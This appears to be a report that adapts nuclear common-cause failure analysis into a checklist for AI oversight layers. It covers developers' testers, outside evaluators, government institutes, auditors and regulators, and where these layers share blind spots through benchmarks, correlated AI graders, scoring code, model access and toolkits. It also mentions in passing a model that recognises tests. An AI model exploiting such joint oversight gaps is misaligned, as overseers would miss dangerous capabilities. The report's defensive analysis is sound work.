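Some causes, such as poor safety culture, are hard to code because they rarely appear in failure reports. ICDE's analysts use the term "safety culture" broadly, to include formal management systems as well as staff attitudes and compliance with rules. Chatri and colleagues summarise a study, finished but unpublished when they wrote, that screened about 2,000 events and kept 142 with signs of poor safety culture.

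The analysts started from an existing list of the attributes of a good safety culture, and added some that they found missing during their first workshop. Because some reports say much more than others, they gave each deficit they identified a weight for their certainty:

- 1 if the report stated it explicitly, or if the expert could not reasonably imagine the event without it;
- 0.5 if it was very likely but another cause was possible;
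- 0.1 if the report gave it only some support.

An event's score is the sum of its weights. Suppose a report contains an explicit statement that the crew ignored the work plan, evidence making it very likely that nobody questioned an odd reading, and a hint of weak leadership. The score is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. About 100 events scored above 0.7, and 12 scored above 3.2, which requires at least four deficits.

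The weights sensibly keep guesses from counting as much as facts. But the total combines how sure the analysts were with how many problems they saw, so ten faint hints score the same as one documented deficit. A detailed report also gives analysts more to find, so a high score may partly reflect a thorough author.

A human action or an inadequate procedure was the event cause in about 77% of the 142 events. Those two causes account for roughly 23% of the database as a whole, going by the ratios in the Nuclear Energy Agency's study of human error. Part of this gap arises because analysts recognise poor safety culture largely from people skipping steps or ignoring rules. A report on a corroded shaft seldom mentions anybody's attitude, even if bad management is why nobody replaced the shaft.

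The count also depends on how hard analysts look. In the human-error study, the Nuclear Energy Agency found 34 events in the whole database that earlier analysts had marked as interesting for safety culture. Analysts had checked only about half of the database for such markings, and the agency expected the rest to add only a limited number. The dedicated safety-culture study then found 142. It used a larger database and perhaps a looser standard, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but 34 would still have been a poor estimate of how common the problem was.

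The deficits most often concerned work planning, followed by individual responsibility. Chatri and colleagues point out that one procedure usually covers every component in a group and that the same people often carry it out, so they suggest using different staff as a defence. They also caution that only a pattern across several events can establish a cultural problem.

### New categories and empty ones

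The two types of event that ICDE added most recently still have few records. Digital instruments and controls are becoming more common in reactors, and five of the ten digital events recorded so far were complete failures, compared with 8% of events in the whole database. Digital events also have the highest apparent rate of any type, at 0.169 per group-year, but that rate is based on only 59 group-years, and the project plans to focus on qualitative lessons from these events for now. Digital systems are arguably the closest nuclear analogue to AI oversight, because every copy of a program has the same mistakes, but they also have the least nuclear data.

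The database lists zero group-years for the nine cross-component events, so nobody can calculate their rate. Counting group-years is hard because an analyst must first decide which unlike components belong together, and subtle dependencies are the ones nobody thought of beforehand. The same problem arises in calculating how often a test team, an outside evaluator and a regulator fail together.

A category can also be nearly empty because the relevant events are rare. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Operational Experience on Common-Cause Failures due to External Environmental Factors* covers 64 events from 1977 to 2015, many involving debris, sand or marine life. It includes no experience of earthquakes apart from one suspected weakness, yet earthquakes can disable several components at once. Similarly, the lack of a matching AI incident is a bad reason on its own to delete a question from the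 coupling checklist.

In the environmental study, only 42% of events were coded with "abnormal environmental stress" as the event cause. The environment contributed indirectly to the rest, so a search for that code alone would have missed them.

### What a borrowed checklist can take from this record

The findings above came from different kinds of work, and the table sorts them by what the analysts needed.

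| Finding | What the analysts needed |
|---|---|
| Human errors are more common among complete failures | Codes to select the events, and pooled data to test the difference |
| Shared failures are much more frequent in some equipment than in other equipment | Pooled data, with a count of the groups and years observed |
| Different components can contain the same part | Event descriptions |
| Staff overrode correct safety advice | Event descriptions |
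| Poor planning of work was the most common safety-culture deficit | Event descriptions, and a new set of codes for what the analysts read there |
| Failures can link components of different types | A few odd events, and later a new class to collect more of them |

Pooled data are the hardest of these to copy. According to Chatri and colleagues, an exchange like ICDE requires enough countries willing to combine their records, more detailed data than public reports contain, legal protection for that data and a long commitment. Each member must also formally declare that its data are complete. Without a similar exchange for AI overseers, nobody can say how often two of them fail together. The nuclear percentages can't substitute for that data, so the order of questions in an AI checklist should not be based on, for example, the 68% for hardware.

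The codes transfer more easily. They worked well as a filter in the human-error study, where two fields were enough to pick out 397 candidates that would have taken a long time to find by reading. They worked less well when the link was between components in different systems, because the general codes often didn't show what the components shared. A checklist for AI oversight can use the coupling codes as prompts, as long as the analyst has to name the specific shared part and can't just answer "yes, they share hardware".

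Each answer on the AI checklist also needs a written description. In the ICDE records, the connector, the grease and the drawing appeared only in the descriptions, which analysts had to search by keyword because the records had no field for links between systems. The AI checklist is new, so it can include a question about which other overseers the same problem could affect.

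## Step one: define the oversight group and what counts as failure

Before ICDE's analysts code any event, they write down which components they are watching, what the components should do and where each one begins and ends. Without that record, two analysts could disagree about whether the same two broken pumps were a case of common-cause failure. An analyst of AI oversight should write an equivalent record before asking what the overseers share.

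Every step uses the same example task, catching a dangerous cyber or biological capability in a new model before the developer releases it. Five layers could help: the developer's own testers, a private outside evaluator, a government institute, an independent auditor and a regulator. Together they form the oversight group, the set of layers that should back each other up on that task.

### How nuclear analysts set up a group

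The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2011 guidelines give each type of component a boundary. A centrifugal pump's boundary includes its motor, power leads and circuit breaker, but excludes any starting control circuit that also controls other equipment. A bad breaker therefore counts as the pump's own failure, while a fault in a shared control circuit counts as a functional dependency.

By the same rule, an outside evaluator's boundary would include its staff, tests and computers, but not its access to the model, because the developer grants access to several overseers. If the developer withholds the model from all of them, they all fail, and the analyst has to record this separately as a functional dependency.

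The observed population is the full set of similar components that could fail from a common cause. For pumps, this is usually two to four in one system. Here, it is the oversight group. Analysts following the guidelines assume that the components in a population are alike and describe any exceptions. The five overseers have little in common except the task, so their differences need a fuller description than those within a set of pumps would.

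The exposed population is all the components in that set that the cause of a given event could have reached, whether or not they were harmed. Suppose a plant installs faulty seals in three of its four pumps, and all three fail. ICDE would call this a complete common-cause failure because every exposed pump failed. An analyst who wrongly counted the fourth pump as exposed would record only a partial failure.

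An overseer that was never exposed to a problem could easily be mistaken for one that withstood it. Suppose the developer, the evaluator and the government institute all miss a biological capability because their tests are out of date, and the auditor isn't due until the following spring. The auditor has had no involvement with that model, so recording it as "working" would make the group look more robust than it is.

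A failure mode is the function that a component failed to perform. Pumps have two main ones, failure to start and failure to run. A pump that loses its lubrication usually starts and then seizes, which is a failure to run, but if a protective device stops it from starting at all, the analyst codes a failure to start. ICDE keeps a separate record for each mode. For the AI task, three modes seem enough:

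- **Failure to test:** the layer never examines the model for the capability, or starts too late to finish.
- **Failure to detect:** the layer examines the model and finds nothing.
- **Failure to report:** the layer finds the capability, but the people deciding on the release don't learn of it in time.

If the developer hears a clear warning and releases the model anyway, the layer that gave the warning has worked. The analyst should record the developer's decision as a separate problem.

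The last tool is the time window. For standby equipment, the guidelines give full weight to two impairments that arise or are discovered within one test cycle, the time between two tests of the same component. The weight falls to 0.5 and then 0.1 as the gap approaches ICDE's limit of two cycles. If the fault's start time is known, that is the time that counts. In one of the guidelines' examples, temporary strainers from a plant's commissioning were found in several pipelines during outages a year apart. The event still gets full weight because the mistakes happened at about the same time.

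If two evaluators drop the same biology test in January, and one notices in March and the other in November, they shared a blind spot from January to March.

### The five layers at the end of 2026

| Layer | What it should detect | Legal footing | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's testers | Dangerous capabilities, including cyber and biological ones | Partly law (EU and some US states), partly voluntary | Before and after release |
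| Private outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to let it test | Voluntary | Before or after release |
| Government institute | Cyber and biological capabilities in the UK; mainly cyber under the current US order | Voluntary | Before release, if the developer gives access |
| Independent auditor | Failures to follow the developer's own safety framework | Law in Illinois from 2028, otherwise voluntary | Once a year in Illinois |
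| Regulator | Breaches of the law, serious incidents and, in the EU, systemic risks | Law | Mostly after release |

**The developer.** The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 has a similar rule and also requires a report before each new model is deployed, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A framework describes the developer's own approach, so the developer still largely chooses the tests and thresholds.

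Six companies went further at the end of September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has four layers, which Business Standard explains in *US AI accord*: companies monitor their models, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats; an internal team checks that the monitoring works; an external auditor or evaluator checks it again; and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

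**The private evaluator.** In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. No law requires either company to keep its pledge, and *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

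The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand a model. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

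The main US arrangement for testing models before release comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models the framework covers. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

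**The auditor.** Illinois will require an annual audit of developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, and the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer may redact the report before sending it to the state, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety (DLA Piper, 2026).

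California's SB 813 gives the state until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. Developers don't have to hire one. Those that do may pay it market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reports.

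The regulator is the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, require measures against a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so these powers mostly help after release.

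State regulators also act late. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California allows 15 days. As of 2 December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

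### Which layers are really backups

Only the developer, the private evaluator and the government institute regularly look for the dangerous capability itself before release. Of these, only the developer is legally required to, so the other two could stop without anyone breaking a law.

The Illinois auditor instead checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If that framework relies on a biology test that is too easy, the auditor may correctly report full compliance while the model has a dangerous capability. The audit still helps indirectly by catching a developer that skips the tests it promised to run.

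The auditor and the regulator therefore stay in the observed population, but they belong to the exposed population for a given release only if they examined something about that model beforehand. For most releases at the end of 2026, that probably leaves at most three exposed layers.

An analyst should count the examinations people actually carried out instead of the legal requirements, because one audit may satisfy two requirements. SB 813 directs California to accept, where practicable, an audit report written for a similar requirement elsewhere. Illinois officials must list federal rules at least as strict as the state's, so that following them can satisfy the matching state duties, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both provisions spare companies duplicate work.

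The list of layers may also change soon, so every oversight record needs a date. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new duties on third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

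### Choices that change the result

The analyst has to decide whether a component is a whole organisation or one team. If a developer counts as one component, the analysis can't show its internal teams backing each other up. If every team counts, the accord's four layers look like four chances to catch a danger. Neither seems right. A workable rule is to count a unit as a component if it examines the model itself and could reach a different conclusion from the others.

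The company's testers count under this rule, and so does an external evaluator that runs its own tests. An internal team that only checks whether the monitoring software is switched on does not count, and neither does a board committee that only reads reports. Both may still be valuable, for example by making sure somebody acts on a warning, but they can't find a capability that all the testers missed.

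Suppose a developer releases four dangerous models in a year, and two oversight layers each miss 10% of such models independently. The chance that both layers miss the same model at least once is about 4%. The chance that each layer misses at least one model during the year, not necessarily the same one, is about 12%. An analyst who counts joint failures by year instead of by release would therefore find about three times as many, even though the layers have no shared cause of failure.

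A single release is therefore the better window for this task, but it can hide a lasting fault. If two layers use the same outdated test all year, one may miss a model in March and the other a different model in September. The analyst should record when each fault began, as ICDE does with the strainers, and note the overlap even if no single model got past both layers.

The definition of failure should settle whether a weak finding counts as a miss. For example, an evaluator might report that a model "could assist with some steps" of an attack without saying how much it could help or whether that is a concern. Suppose that, out of ten dangerous models, an oversight layer clearly flags six, gives a vague warning about three and finds nothing in one. Its miss rate is 10% if vague warnings count as catches and 40% if they don't. For two independent layers with this record, the joint miss rate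 is 1% under the first definition and 16% under the second.

In the running example, a finding counts as a catch only if it names the capability and is clear enough to justify delaying the release or adding safeguards. Vague warnings get an intermediate grade, as degraded pumps do. The analyst should set this threshold before looking at cases, because after an accident almost any vague sentence can look like an ignored warning.

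The definition of failure should also cover lateness. ICDE's pump guidelines don't count a missed deadline for a routine test as a failure if the pump would still have worked. By analogy, a late evaluation report isn't a failure if the finding reached the developer before it decided to release the model. If the finding arrived only after the release, it is a failure to report, even if the testing was good.

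### A boundary drawn badly

Suppose an analyst lists "the US government" as one component, whose task is to review new models before release. The executive order seems to support this, since it gives developers a way to provide the government with early access. If a developer hands over a model for 30 days and the government raises no concerns, the analyst records that the government examined the model and found nothing.

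But the order's testing covers only cyber capabilities, so any biological testing would have to happen elsewhere, perhaps at CAISSI, which no longer publishes its reports. The testing framework that the White House finalised in August was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A model with a dangerous biological capability could spend the full 30 days with the government without anybody testing for it. The analyst would then record a failure to detect, or even a clean result, instead of a failure to test.

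Counting a layer that never checks the models causes a large error even if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous models together miss one in 1,000. If one of the three never checks them, the other two miss one in 100.

A better record lists the NSA's cyber testing and the government's biological testing as separate components, with the biological one marked "unknown" until somebody finds evidence that the testing took place. Splitting them doesn't make them independent, since they may still have a lot in common, but it lets the analyst give different answers for cyber and biology.

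A bill introduced in November would include biological, chemical and radiological weapons in a mandatory NSA review of AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would also let the developer deploy the model if the government didn't finish the review in time. Under such a law, an overdue review would count as a failure to test, because the model could be deployed without being reviewed.

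## Step two: check for shared tests, tools and information

In the running example, three overseers regularly look for dangerous capabilities before a release: the developer's testers, the outside evaluator and the government institute. They make three pairs, and each of ICDE's three specific hardware codes becomes a question to ask about each pair.

| Category | Question for each pair | Evidence that would answer it |
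|---|---|---|
| Internal parts (HC) | Do both layers use the same test items, AI graders or scoring code? | Lists of test items and their sources, the name of every grading model, the scoring code |
| System layout (HS) | Do both layers depend on one source for the model, or for facts about it? | Access agreements, the exact model version and settings that each layer tested, the documents that each one read |
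| Build quality (HQ) | Did the same software or the same supplier put both layers' tests together? | Software versions, contracts, the names of the people who wrote or adapted the tests |

The analyst answers with the name of the shared item, "nothing found" or "not enough information".

### Shared test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model reads a bug description and edits the code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes a set of hidden tests. Developers have widely reported their results on it. OpenAI considers tracking such abilities an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks.

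In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported two faults in the benchmark. The first was that the hidden tests often rejected correct code. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems). Some tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that it left out.

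Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every fair problem would score about 84% at most, unless it got lucky or had seen the answers. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Overseers who took that slowdown for a limit of the models would all have been misled by the same unfair problems.

The second fault was that models had seen the material in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task, for some problems. The three competing companies had presumably trained their models on the same public code.

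Overly strict tests could hide a dangerous ability by making a model look weaker than it is. Exposure to the test in training makes the model look stronger, which at worst causes a false alarm if the test is for a dangerous ability. But if the test is whether the model refuses harmful requests, memorised answers would hide the danger.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test set from the company Scale AI. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro while developers were switching, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS runs the models itself, so an analyst who asked only who did the testing would count it as a separate check, even though CAIS and the developers used the same test items.

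OpenAI then audited the replacement too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement.

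The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, as OpenAI estimates, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work. This was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so the agents seem to have been worse at noticing lenient tests. The deeper review covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so there may be more lenient tests among the other 445.

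OpenAI sells models that these sets rank, so it has some interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. But others had also found problems. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In a comment on a critical forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one reader reports auditing the whole set, finding 15–24% of the cases unsolvable, and getting no reply after telling the maintainers. Nobody has verified that audit, and the estimates differ, but together these findings make it hard to dismiss OpenAI's result as self-serving.

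Keeping test items private prevents leaks but not errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share with errors at 42%.

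All three sets measure coding or mathematics, and the cyber and biology tests in the running example may be better or worse. But experts had reviewed SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath before these errors were found, so an overseer has little reason to assume that its biology questions are free of errors.

The defence against shared test items is diversity, meaning that the people responsible for each oversight layer write much of its test themselves. Separate authors will still make some of the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's independent programmers did. New items also don't help against a model that recognises any test as a test, which step three covers.

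A defence that takes less effort is to use the pattern of models' answers to find faulty questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assume that one underlying ability explains most of a model's score on a test, which gives an expected range for various statistics on each question. The method flags questions outside that range, such as one that strong models fail and weak models pass, and experts then review them. Across nine widely used tests, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The method is likely to do worse on a question that every model fails, because a wrong answer key can then produce the same pattern as a very hard question.

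### Shared AI graders

Many tests ask for written answers, which evaluators often grade with another AI model. Suppose a developer grades its biology test with its own model, and the outside evaluator grades a different test with a competitor's model. The two layers share neither a test nor a grading model, but several studies suggest that they may still make the same grading errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different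 companies.

A judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, and will mark the right answer as wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is more worrying for oversight, since the newest model may well be better than the model that grades it.

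Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity more carefully. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A basic measure of similarity therefore counts only the excess:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

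If the two models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since better models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still substantial, between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

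A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem if its members err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. A standard formula turns the average correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into a number of effectively independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

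Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people on items that people often dispute, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable alternative readings of a sentence.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

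If two graders each miss a share p and their errors have correlation ρ, the share both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 8% and ρ = 0.56, both miss about 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second grader repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes. Nobody has measured ρ for graders of dangerous biology or cyber answers, and it could be very different from 0.56.

In this study, using a second grader from another company gave little protection against shared errors. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's own models. Mixing strong and weak models worked better, as adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that the mixed panel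 had the best majority-vote accuracy, yet on one of the two tests it scored 91.5%, against 93.3% for the three-company panel.

A better defence for oversight is to have people grade a sample of the answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. In the running example, experts could grade a random sample from each layer, plus every answer the graders disagree on. The random sample matters more, because graders with the same blind spot don't disagree about the mistakes it causes.

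### Shared scoring code

Parts other than the grader can also spoil a result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a fault in the study's own scoring code. One rule looked for a single capital letter and took it as the model's answer, without checking whether the question offered that letter as an option. An answer beginning "I think" could, in principle, count as option I. The rule caused errors of 32–41 percentage points, enough to change the ranking of the systems under test. The main scoring code checked the letter against the valid options, so it did not have this fault.

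They also ran a test for bias in which the models never chose the "unknown" option because the code that loaded the questions had left out the answer choices. The surrounding software therefore appeared to have made the models much more biased. The 0% result prompted someone to investigate, but a fault that shifted scores by five points might have gone unnoticed.

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) recommends checking for such faults with differential testing, in which two independent pieces of scoring code grade the same answers and any disagreement counts as a warning. One widely used tool had given a fairly small model almost perfect scores on all the summarising tasks in a test. The paper argues that without a second implementation, the tool's own output becomes the standard of truth. The overseers in the running example could do this by exchanging a set of answers and comparing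 the scores. They would need separately written code, because two copies of the same scoring rule will always agree.

### One source for the model and the facts about it

In step one, a developer that withholds its model from every overseer counted as a functional dependency. The layout question covers anything that reaches every overseer but is flawed, like a pipe with trapped air that feeds two pumps.

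If a developer gives the evaluator and the institute an early version of a model and then trains it further before release, both could test it competently and miss a dangerous ability that appeared later. Both could also miss an ability if they receive the final model with poor instructions for running it, or if they choose what to test from a developer's report that doesn't mention that ability.

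Instructions matter because a model's results depend on the software around it. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 94 minutes with METR's old test software and 78 minutes with its new software, on the same tasks. METR suspects that the old set-up, including its prompts, got slightly better work from the model. If a developer gave every outside tester the same weak set-up, all of them would underestimate the model.

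Access also limits which errors evaluators can correct later. When METR improved its tasks and software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. METR also gives other reasons, such as some models being far from the frontier when they were released, so it is unclear how many re-tests it lost this way. But when a developer retires a model, no evaluator who later finds a fault in their tests can repeat them on that model.

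Information can also flow from the evaluator to the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses, so an evaluator who tests an OpenAI model on that part is using problems OpenAI could have seen. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the analyst should record it, because a comparison with another company's model depends on neither company having trained on them.

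A suitable defence is a second way to access the model. An evaluator can test the released version through the public service and compare it with the version the developer supplied earlier, which would at least reveal a late change. Access agreements could state the exact model version and guarantee repeat tests for some years. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model without depending on the developer's goodwill, although this mostly helps after release. The auditor in Illinois has no such independent source of facts, since it mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework.

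Open-weight models largely remove this coupling because anyone can download them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart tested the cyber abilities of one such model, Kimi K3, in what UK AISI describes as a joint evaluation. A joint evaluation counts as one examination on the checklist, so an analyst who counted it as two would overstate the protection.

### Tests built with the same software

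UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for building, running and scoring tests of AI models, in May 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists the evaluators METR and Apollo Research among its users, along with unnamed government institutions. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI names no AI developer as a user, so it is unknown whether developers' own testers use Inspect.

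METR and Apollo Research each gave up its own toolkit. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* announces Apollo's change after a three-month trial, and *Vivaria*, the web page for METR's former tool, recommends Inspect for new projects. Both decisions make sense for the organisations themselves, but two private evaluators and the UK institute now build tests on the same software instead of three separate toolkits.

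METR's move also shows that the evaluators are losing a way to check one toolkit against another. Before switching, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both toolkits. Two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old one. On the newer set of tasks, the three models METR compared scored almost the same in both, so METR considers the software a small part of the change in its estimates. That is reassuring, but METR could find this out only because it still had a second working toolkit.

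Some faults in shared software also matter most before a release. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect records a fix on 31 October for a fault that affected Claude models the software didn't recognise. Runs failed with an error message when the tools available to the model changed. Toolkits are least likely to recognise unreleased models, so such a fault could affect several evaluators while they are testing a new one. The error message is easy to notice, but the danger is that a team counts crashed runs as tasks the model couldn't do.

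The ready-made tests also have a common supplier. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how volunteers adapt tests from academic papers for Inspect Evals, with a project manager and another engineer reviewing each adaptation. If a volunteer misreads a paper and the reviewers miss it, every user of that test inherits the mistake. Two overseers could each truthfully report using a published academic test and still share the same mistake. The nuclear equivalent is one contractor mounting two pumps out of line. A firm that sets up tests for several AI developers would create the same kind of link between them.

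UK AISI already offers one useful defence, version numbers for its tests. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that a test's number goes up when a change makes new results incomparable with old ones. If both overseers record that number, they can check whether a fault found later affected them both. Version numbers don't break the coupling, though. To do that, evaluators would have to keep a second toolkit working and regularly run a sample of tests in it, as METR did once. This might take fairly little effort, since METR is only reducing its work on Vivaria and the code remains public.

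### When sharing is worth the risk

A toolkit that many people use and repair probably has fewer faults than one that a small team writes alone. Apollo Research told UK AISI that Inspect had features Apollo would need months to build. An evaluator that spends those months on better biology questions may catch more dangers, even though it shares a tool with other evaluators.

The formula from the start of the report, βp + ((1 − β)p)², gives a rough idea of how much better the shared tool has to be. Suppose two evaluators with separate toolkits each miss 10% of dangerous models, and a tenth of those misses have a common cause. Then 1.81% of dangerous models get past both evaluators. If sharing a toolkit raised the proportion of misses with a common cause to half, each evaluator's miss rate would have to fall below about 3.6% for the pair to miss fewer models than before. These figures are invented,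 but they suggest that sharing has to improve each overseer a lot before it improves their joint protection. An improvement that large is plausible for a new institute with few engineers and less so for an experienced evaluator.

A small set of shared test items has a different benefit because it is a good way to find faults in access. If the developer and the evaluator run identical items and get different scores, something else must differ, such as the model version, the settings or the scoring code.

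Two oversight layers could reasonably share a toolkit and a few dozen test items while each writes the rest of its own cyber and biology items and checks its graders against its own experts. The case for separation is strongest for the test items, because an overseer can't detect an ability that nobody in either layer thought to test.

### The hardware rows for the running example

The table records what public sources support for the three pairs in December 2026.

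| Category | Developer and outside evaluator | Developer and government institute | Outside evaluator and government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal parts | Not enough information about cyber and biology items or graders | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| System layout | Model access: the evaluator tests what the developer supplies | Model access, unless the weights are public | Both rely on the developer's access before release |
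| Build quality | Not enough information about the developer's toolkit | Not enough information about the developer's toolkit | Inspect, if the evaluator is METR or Apollo Research and the institute is the UK's |

Five of the nine cells are blank, including the whole row for internal parts, where the audits found the worst faults. An institute that wanted to fill them would struggle because evaluators can't simply publish their biology questions for comparison. The questions could end up in training data, and some may be hazardous.

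They could instead give the lists to one person both trust, who reports only the overlap. Software could also compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each question's text, so that neither side has to reveal its questions. Fingerprints catch only exact copies, so a person would still have to read at least a sample from both lists to find questions reworded from the same source.

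## Step three: check for shared timing, procedures, people and surroundings

This step turns ICDE's operational and environmental codes into questions about when and how overseers test, who does the testing, and in what surroundings. The hardware codes were used earlier to ask what overseers test with.

| Category | Question for each pair | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Test schedule (OMS) | Does one date limit how long both layers can test? | The dates on which each layer got access, and the release date |
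| Test procedure (OMP) | Do both layers follow the same written method? | Test protocols, and the standards that each layer cites |
| Test staff (OMF) | Do the same people, or people from the same team, test for both layers? | Staff lists, past employers, conflict-of-interest rules |
| Operating procedure (OP) | Does one rule decide what both layers count as dangerous, or what they may report? | Thresholds, contracts with the developer |
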